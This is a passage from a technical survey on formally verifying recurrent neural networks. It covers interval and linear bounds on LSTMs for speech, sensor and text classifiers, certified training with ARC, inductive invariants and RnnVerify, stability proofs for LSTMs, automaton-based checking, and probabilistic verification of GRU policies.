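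If the range of y contains zero, meaning the perturbation can silence that frequency, the lower line is the constant 0. When this happens for every frequency in a band, the band's energy has a lower limit of 0 and its logarithm has no lower limit.

#### The logarithm

The logarithm is concave, so the chord is the lower line and a tangent the upper one. For a band energy e between l and u, with l > 0:

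```
lower:   log l + (e − l)·log(u/l)/(u − l)
upper:   2e/(l + u) − 1 + log((l + u)/2)
```

The upper line touches the curve at the midpoint. The paper's text describes this line as parallel to the chord, but a parallel line through that point would cut the curve, so the formula is the valid version.

The logarithm is steep near zero, which makes quiet bands hard to bound. If a perturbation can move a Fourier coefficient up or down by 0.005, the logarithm of the coefficient's square varies by 0.02 when the coefficient is 1 and by 2.2 when it is 0.01. The loudest sample in a recording sets the allowance for all samples, including those in nearly silent frames. This may be one reason why Prover can certify only such small perturbations.

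Linear bounds also preserve the connection between bands, which exists because one sample of the wave affects every band in its frame. When intervals replaced the linear bounds for the square and the logarithm, Prover's certified share on spoken digits fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. Both comparisons used one fixed plane on each side of a gate product. At −80 dB, the choice between Prover's and DeepPrism's planes inside the LSTM changed the result by only two percentage points.

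### Decibels and what a listener hears

The decibel level compares the largest change δ in any sample with the loudest sample of the recording s:

```
level  =  20·log₁₀( max|δ| / max|s| )
```

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten. The last column gives the change in steps of a 16-bit recording, which stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. These values apply if the loudest sample uses the full range.

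| Level | Largest change, relative to loudest sample | 16-bit steps |
|---|---|---|
| −70 dB | 1/3,162 | 10 |
| −80 dB | 1/10,000 | 3.3 |
| −90 dB | 1/31,623 | 1.0 |
| −100 dB | 1/100,000 | 0.3 |
| −110 dB | 1/316,228 | 0.1 |

At −100 dB, the permitted change is smaller than the smallest difference a 16-bit file can store. Conversation is roughly 60 dB louder than the quietest sound a person can hear, so at that volume even a change of −70 dB would be near the limit of hearing. The proofs rule out attacks that nobody would notice, but they do not cover background noise, another microphone or another speaker's voice.

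The digit classifier has two LSTM layers with 32 units each and reads each recording as about 15 overlapping 32-millisecond frames. It is 83.6% accurate. At −70 dB, Prover certified about twice as many recordings with optimised planes as with fixed ones.

Google Speech Commands is harder because it has 35 words, so each proof must rule out 34 other classes. On a network with two LSTM layers of 50 units and 80% accuracy, Prover with optimised planes certified 75% of the first 100 correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Lin and colleagues later tested finer divisions of the gate products on this dataset. At −100 dB, switching from four triangles to 16 rectangles raised the share DeepPrism certified from 52% to 67% and the time from 201 to 458 seconds. At −80 dB, no division certified more than 6%.

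### Motion sensors

Ryou and colleagues also verified a much larger network, with four LSTM layers of 256 units that together compute 3,072 gate products per time step. It recognises six activities with 88% accuracy from half-second windows of accelerations and rotation speeds, measured 50 times a second. The researchers certified more inputs with optimised planes than with fixed planes at every perturbation size they tested.

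Despite its size, this network took less time to verify than the speech classifiers. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to its six classes, which leave only five rival classes to check. For a classifier with many classes, the number of rivals can therefore affect verification time more than the number of units does.

### Balls around words

A text network first turns each word into a vector, its embedding. The simplest perturbation lets this vector move within a ball of radius ε, as with a frame of sensor data. But a small ball around the embedding of "movie" may contain no other word's embedding. In that case, only the original vector can occur in a text, out of the infinitely many that the proof covers.

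Lin and colleagues defend such balls by arguing that their embeddings place words with similar meanings close together. This makes the direction of the perturbation plausible, but it does not show that a ball of the tested size reaches even the nearest synonym. A larger ball would include more vectors that belong to no word, and possibly words that should change the answer, since embeddings learned from shared contexts can place "good" near "bad".

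The alternative is to list the permitted edits. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, describe each edit by a rule that finds matching words, a rule that replaces them, and a maximum number of uses. Their main experiments combine three edits: deleting a stop word such as "the" or "to", duplicating a word, and substituting a synonym. An LSTM with ordinary training correctly rated "this is pretty dicey material" as negative, but switched to positive when "is" was replaced with "becomes" and both "pretty" and the full stop were duplicated.

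The resulting claim covers real sentences, including sentences of different lengths. The set of sentences is finite, so a program could in principle run the network on every one, but the number grows too fast for this to be practical. For example, a sentence with eight stop words and ten other words that have five synonyms each has about 43,500 versions with up to two deletions and two substitutions.

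### ARC: sharing states between sentences

ARC, the verifier by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this enumeration in two ways. Edited sentences often begin alike, so ARC computes the LSTM state after a shared beginning only once. It also merges the states of different beginnings into one box.

Let B(j, e) be a box that contains every possible state, hidden and cell state together, after the first j words of the original have been processed with the edits e. Here e counts how many edits of each kind have been used. For deletions and substitutions, B(j, e) is the smallest box that contains these three:

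```
cell( xⱼ , B(j−1, e) )                            word j unchanged
cell( synonyms of xⱼ , B(j−1, e less one substitution) )
B(j−1, e less one deletion)                       word j deleted
```

The program includes the line for an edit only if that edit is allowed at word j. "Synonyms of xⱼ" stands for the smallest box containing the synonyms' embeddings, and "cell" evaluates the LSTM with interval arithmetic. A duplication would apply the cell twice to the same word.

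With exactly one deletion from "to the", the LSTM either reads "the" from its initial state (if "to" is deleted) or keeps the state it had after "to" (if "the" is deleted). The program encloses both states in one box and continues from that box with the next word. At the end, it joins the boxes for all permitted numbers of edits and checks whether every state in the joined box gives the correct class.

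A sentence of 20 words with up to two deletions and two substitutions needs at most 9 boxes per position, or 180 in total, not counting the starting state. The work grows linearly with sentence length, while the number of edited sentences can grow much faster.

Merging loses precision. If one beginning leads to a state between 1 and 2 and another to a state between 10 and 12, the joined interval runs from 1 to 12 and includes 5, which neither beginning can produce. Interval arithmetic inside the cell adds more error. The result is almost useless on an ordinary LSTM, though training can change that.

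### Training against the bounds

The boxes give an upper limit on the network's loss over all permitted edits. Certified training includes this limit in the training objective, so it favours weights that keep the boxes narrow. Zhang and colleagues begin with normal training and gradually increase both how much the limit counts in the objective and the size of the synonym sets.

The table gives their results for an LSTM that classifies film reviews, with up to two deletions and two substitutions. Because the number of possible edits is finite, they could also find the true percentage of robust reviews by enumeration. All figures are percentages of the whole test set, including misclassified reviews.

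| Training | Accuracy | Truly robust | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.6 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| With randomly edited reviews | 84.0 | 74.4 | 5.5 |
| Against HotFlip attacks | 84.0 | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| Against ARC's bounds | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |

The normal LSTM is robust on 68.9% of the reviews, but ARC can prove this for only 4.6%. Training on edited or attacked reviews makes the network more robust but not easier to verify. Training against the bounds makes it both more robust and easier to verify, but lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Most of the increase in the certified percentage therefore comes from the network being easier to verify, and a smaller part from it being more robust.

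A comparison with POPQORN supports this. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 reviews with up to three substitutions each, giving POPQORN a ball large enough to reach all the synonyms. On the normally trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%, as expected from POPQORN's tighter bounds. On the LSTM trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC 67%. POPQORN crashed on 45% of the reviews in the second test, so its true performance there is uncertain, but even if it had certified all of those, it would only have matched ARC. ARC took 0.17 seconds per review and POPQORN 12.7 minutes.

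More edits widen the boxes. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM for up to two duplications and two substitutions, then varied the limit for each edit:

| Limit for each edit | Truly robust | Certified by ARC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 49.5% |
| 5 | not enumerated | 41.7% |

With five of each, a single review can have around ten billion versions, but certifying the whole test set took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

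Training for no more edits than necessary also helps. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained LSTMs with interval bounds against any number of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on longer reviews from IMDB, using a bidirectional LSTM. For one substitution, the network trained with ARC was 87.7% accurate and 77.8% certified, compared with 76.8% and 67.0% for the network trained against unlimited substitutions. A third method, ASCC, trains against estimated worst cases without a guaranteed limit. For two substitutions, its network was truly robust on 80.8% of the reviews, compared with 78.2% for ARC's, but ARC could not certify the ASCC network on any of them.

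Jia and colleagues tested whether such training succeeds by making the LSTM forget most of what it reads. In their artificial task, the network has to determine whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, while an adversary may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The network can solve the task only if it retains the first word through all of these steps. After certified training, interval bounds proved the answer correct for all 1,000 test sequences, which had at most ten words each.

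## Sequences of unlimited length

The verifiers for gated networks described so far work through a fixed number of time steps, and their proofs do not cover the step after that. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a small ReLU network that shows the problem. Its only recurrent unit adds up its inputs:

```
hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)        with h₀ = 0 and every xₜ between −3 and 3
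```

Five inputs can raise the state to at most 15, so a verifier that unrolls five steps can prove that the state stays below 16 during those steps. A sixth input of 3 can then raise it to 18.

This matters for a controller or monitor that runs continuously. A controller that reads its sensors 50 times a second completes 180,000 steps in an hour. Unrolling the cell that many times is impractical, linear bounds would become useless long before the end, and the proof would still cover only the first hour. Engineers could reset the state to h₀ every T steps, so that a proof for T steps covers the whole run, but the network would then forget everything before each reset.

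### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set S of states with two properties:

```
h₀ is in S
cell(x, h) is in S        for every h in S and every permitted input x
```

Every run starts in S and no step leaves it, so S contains every state the network reaches, however long the run. If the claim holds for all states in S, it holds at all times. Checking that no step leaves S requires only one copy of the cell.

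An invariant interval can prove that the state of the unit hₜ = tanh(0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0 and inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, never exceeds 0.5. The interval from −1 to 1 is invariant for any tanh unit that starts inside it, but it is too wide to prove this bound. The interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is narrow enough, and it is invariant because the next state is at most tanh(0.5·0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.380 and, by symmetry, at least −0.380. The interval from −0.3 to 0.3 is not invariant, because a state of 0.3 and an input of 0.2 lead to 0.336.

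A program can find such an interval by starting with the widest one and repeatedly computing which values one step can reach from the current interval. Here the bound falls from 1 to 0.604, 0.464, 0.407 and 0.383, and approaches 0.365. Each of these intervals is an invariant, so the program can stop at 0.464, which already proves the claim.

With several units, one interval per unit may be a poor choice of shape for the invariant. Suppose the recurrent weights of two tanh units rotate the state by 45° and shorten it by 10%, and the input changes each pre-activation by at most 0.01. A disc of radius 0.15 is invariant, but a square has to extend to about ±0.74 to be invariant, because the rotation moves its corners past its original sides.

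Bollig covers the result that the emptiness problem for recurrent networks, which is to decide whether a network accepts any sequence at all, is undecidable in general. This rules out a complete verifier for sequences of unlimited length, so no method can find a suitable invariant in every case where the claim is true.

### RnnVerify: bounds that grow with time

Jacoby and colleagues built a tool, RnnVerify, that searches for invariants automatically. It keeps one copy of the network, turns each stored state into an ordinary input, and adds the time step t as another input. Each stored state h may then take any value in a range that depends on t:

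```
α_L·(t − 1)  ≤  h  ≤  α_U·(t − 1)
```

For the unit that adds up its inputs, α_U = 3 works. RnnVerify confirms this by putting two queries to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks:

1. Is the range an invariant? If the stored value is at most 3(t − 1), adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t, which is the limit for the next step.
2. Does the range prove the claim? For t up to 5 the new state is at most 15, so it cannot reach 16.

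The range is too narrow if the first check fails and too wide if the second fails. With a single unit, RnnVerify adjusts α by repeated halving. Units in the same layer feed into each other, so changing one range can invalidate another. RnnVerify therefore chooses all the ranges of a layer together by solving a mixed-integer program.

On a small network for speaker recognition, RnnVerify settled a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds. RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also ran 2,850 queries on six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons, of which only two to eight carried state between steps. The inputs were 25 fixed vectors, each repeated at every step and perturbed by up to 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds. Each query compared the correct speaker only with the runner-up,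 so the other 18 speakers were not checked.

The table shows how many of the 25 inputs RnnVerify proved for the networks with one recurrent layer.

| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over time to the ranges, which keep growing although the real states usually do not. RnnVerify needs little computation to verify long sequences, but for the same reason it does not handle unlimited ones. Every query has a maximum number of steps, and a range that grows forever will eventually allow a violation. A constant range like ±0.4 would avoid this, but it does not fit the template.

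The number of units seems to be the more serious limit. With eight units, RnnVerify already failed on most inputs at five steps, and the LSTMs in the digit experiments have at least 32. The tool also handles only ReLU networks without gates, and Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs and GRUs to future work. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, also from 2020, uses polytopes instead of separate ranges, for networks that neuroscientists train on decision-making tasks.

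### A fixed limit for the cell state

An LSTM's cell state, unlike a GRU state, can grow at every step. It has a fixed limit if the forget gate always stays below some number f̄ < 1. Let ī be the highest value of the input gate and ḡ the largest magnitude of the candidate. Then

```
|cₜ|  ≤  f̄·|cₜ₋₁| + ī·ḡ

so   |c|  ≤  ī·ḡ / (1 − f̄)   is an invariant
```

Such an f̄ exists whenever the inputs are bounded, because the hidden state is also bounded and the forget gate's pre-activation therefore has a maximum. The resulting limit can still be useless. For example, if f̄ = 0.99 and ī·ḡ = 0.5, the limit is 50, and tanh(50) is practically 1.

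Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, tighten this limit in rounds, like the shrinking intervals for the tanh unit. A limit on the cell state also limits the hidden state, which lowers the maximum of every gate and in turn the limit on the cell state. They prove that each round yields an invariant inside the previous one.

They use these invariants to prove a stronger property called incremental stability. If two runs of the LSTM read the same inputs from different starting states, the states converge. If the inputs differ by a small amount at every step, the states stay within a fixed distance of each other. The proof uses a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries give the greatest possible influence of the old cell and hidden states on the new ones. The LSTM is incrementally stable if every eigenvalue of this matrix has absolute value below 1.

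The tighter invariants can decide whether this test succeeds. Consider an LSTM with one unit, inputs between −1 and 1, no biases, and in all four pre-activations an input weight of 0.5 and a recurrent weight of 0.35:

| Round | Forget gate at most | Cell state at most | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.701 | 1.62 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.674 | 1.28 | 0.97 |

The first invariant, which earlier work used, proves nothing here. The next one proves stability, and further rounds lower the eigenvalue to about 0.95.

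This proves robustness for sequences of unlimited length. If the perturbation in every frame is bounded, the output can change by at most a fixed amount, and if that amount is smaller than the margin between two scores, their order never changes. This bound is often a large overestimate because the matrix uses the worst-case gate values at every step.

The overestimate shows in the recovery time, which Yoshihara and colleagues define as the time the output needs to return to normal after faulty inputs stop. Their theorem bounds it using only the weights. In the one-unit example, a difference that shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per step takes about 90 steps to fall to a hundredth of its original size. Near the steady state for a constant input of 1, the LSTM actually needs about 15. Yoshihara and colleagues also train small LSTMs to have a shorter recovery time, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

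Some networks should not be incrementally stable. For example, a monitor that keeps its alarm on after a fault must stay in a different state than it would have reached without the fault, even if all later inputs are identical. An invariant can still prove safety claims about such a monitor, but convergence cannot be proved because the states do not converge.

### Training an LSTM to be stable

De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks*, prove a weaker property, input-to-state stability. It means that the effect of the starting state fades and that the state then stays within a limit set by the size of the inputs and biases. It does not compare two runs, so it does not give a robustness proof directly. Their condition for one layer is

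```
f̄ + ī·‖U_g‖  <  1
```

where ‖U_g‖ is the largest sum of absolute recurrent weights entering any unit's candidate. The reason is that the old state reaches the new cell state by two routes. The forget gate passes on at most f̄ of it, and the candidate, scaled by the input gate, adds at most ī·‖U_g‖ times as much. If the two add up to less than 1, the old state's influence shrinks at every step. The one-unit LSTM above passes with 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.35 ≈ 0.95.

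Ordinary training does not enforce this condition. De Carli and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective whenever the left side comes too close to 1, and keep only weights that satisfy the condition. They tested this on an oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles, where the network predicts temperatures. The stable LSTM was more accurate than a physics-based model, LSTMs and GRUs trained without the penalty, and a GRU trained with a similar penalty. Enforcing stability therefore need not reduce accuracy, at least when the system being modelled is itself stable, as an oven is.

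These proofs come from a line of work in control theory that developed largely separately from verifiers based on linear bounds. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) gave an earlier condition for input-to-state stability, and *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) extended incremental stability to several layers. De Carli and colleagues report that Bonassi and colleagues proved both kinds of stability for GRUs under similar conditions.

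### Learning an automaton

When the input consists of symbols from a finite alphabet, a program can study a simpler machine in place of the network. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) uses finite automata, which read one symbol at a time and move between a finite number of states. The specification is also an automaton, which accepts the sequences that the network is allowed to accept. For example, it could require every opening tag in a document to have a closing tag somewhere after it.

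Their method, property-directed verification, alternates between learning and checking:

1. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen sequences and builds an automaton that agrees with all the answers.
2. A model checker compares this automaton with the specification, exactly and for sequences of every length. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, the program runs that sequence on the network. The result is either a real error or a correction for the automaton.
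3. If the automaton meets the specification, the program draws random sequences and looks for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Any such sequence also corrects the automaton. If there is none, the program reports that the network satisfies the specification.

The last step makes the guarantee statistical. In the main experiments, it gives 99.95% confidence that a random sequence has less than a 0.05% chance of violating the specification. The guarantee therefore depends on how the random sequences are drawn. They end after each symbol with a fixed probability, so long ones are rare. If that probability is 0.1, only about one sequence in 40,000 has more than 100 symbols, and a network could be wrong on all of those and still meet the guarantee.

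Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTMs to imitate random automata and checked them against 138 specifications. The LSTMs had up to 600 units per layer and four layers, far more than linear bounds can usually handle. The method can check networks this large because it uses only their outputs and never bounds a gate.

| Method | Average time | Specifications with an error found | Average length of error |
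|---|---|---|---|
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 |
| Random testing only | 92 s | 122 | 111 |
| Learn first, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 |

Random testing found slightly more errors, but the erroneous sequences were ten times as long and so harder to understand. The learned automaton also helps to find errors of any length. If an erroneous sequence passes through a loop in the automaton, repeating the loop may give further errors. For one LSTM, repeating "abce" and then adding "e" gave an error for every number of repetitions from 1 to 100. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such loops for 81 of the 109 errors.

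*On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method that directly learns an automaton for the sequences that violate the requirement. If that automaton accepts no sequences, the method gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Otherwise it returns real violations.

### Policies that depend on their history

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings often uses a GRU to remember what it saw earlier. To verify that it never steps into an obstacle, one has to consider every hidden state it might have when it reaches a given position. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) point out that a box around these states also contains many states that no history can produce, which leads to false alarms. They also prove that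 computing the exact volume of the reachable states that cause a violation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic formula.

Their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates the share of reachable states that cause a violation. It records the hidden states that occur at each position during training and uses them to train a classifier that separates reachable from unreachable states. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those classified as reachable, and counts how often the policy chooses the forbidden action. For comparison, Marzari and Marchesini adapted POPQORN's linear bounds to compute the share without sampling. The table gives the average share of violations for agents that cross a grid with obstacles.

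| Grid | GRU units | Linear bounds | RNN-ProVe | Random states, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | none within 45 min | 0.79% | 4.94% |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case, excluding the time to train the classifier. Without the classifier, most of the apparent violations on the smallest grid came from states the agent can never reach.

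The result is an estimate with an error margin, not a proof of safety. For the largest grid, the stated margin is 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true share could be zero or above 3%. The margin may also be too small. The proof adds the classifier's error rate, 1.64% on this grid, directly to the margin, but the classifier accepted only about 127,000 of a million random states. If it wrongly accepted 1.64% of the million, those states would make up 13% of the accepted ones and could distort the share by far more than the margin. A direct check is possible only on the 4 × 4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine the reachable states exactly. There, the linear-bound method gave 1.44% with the exact states and 1.43% with the classifier.
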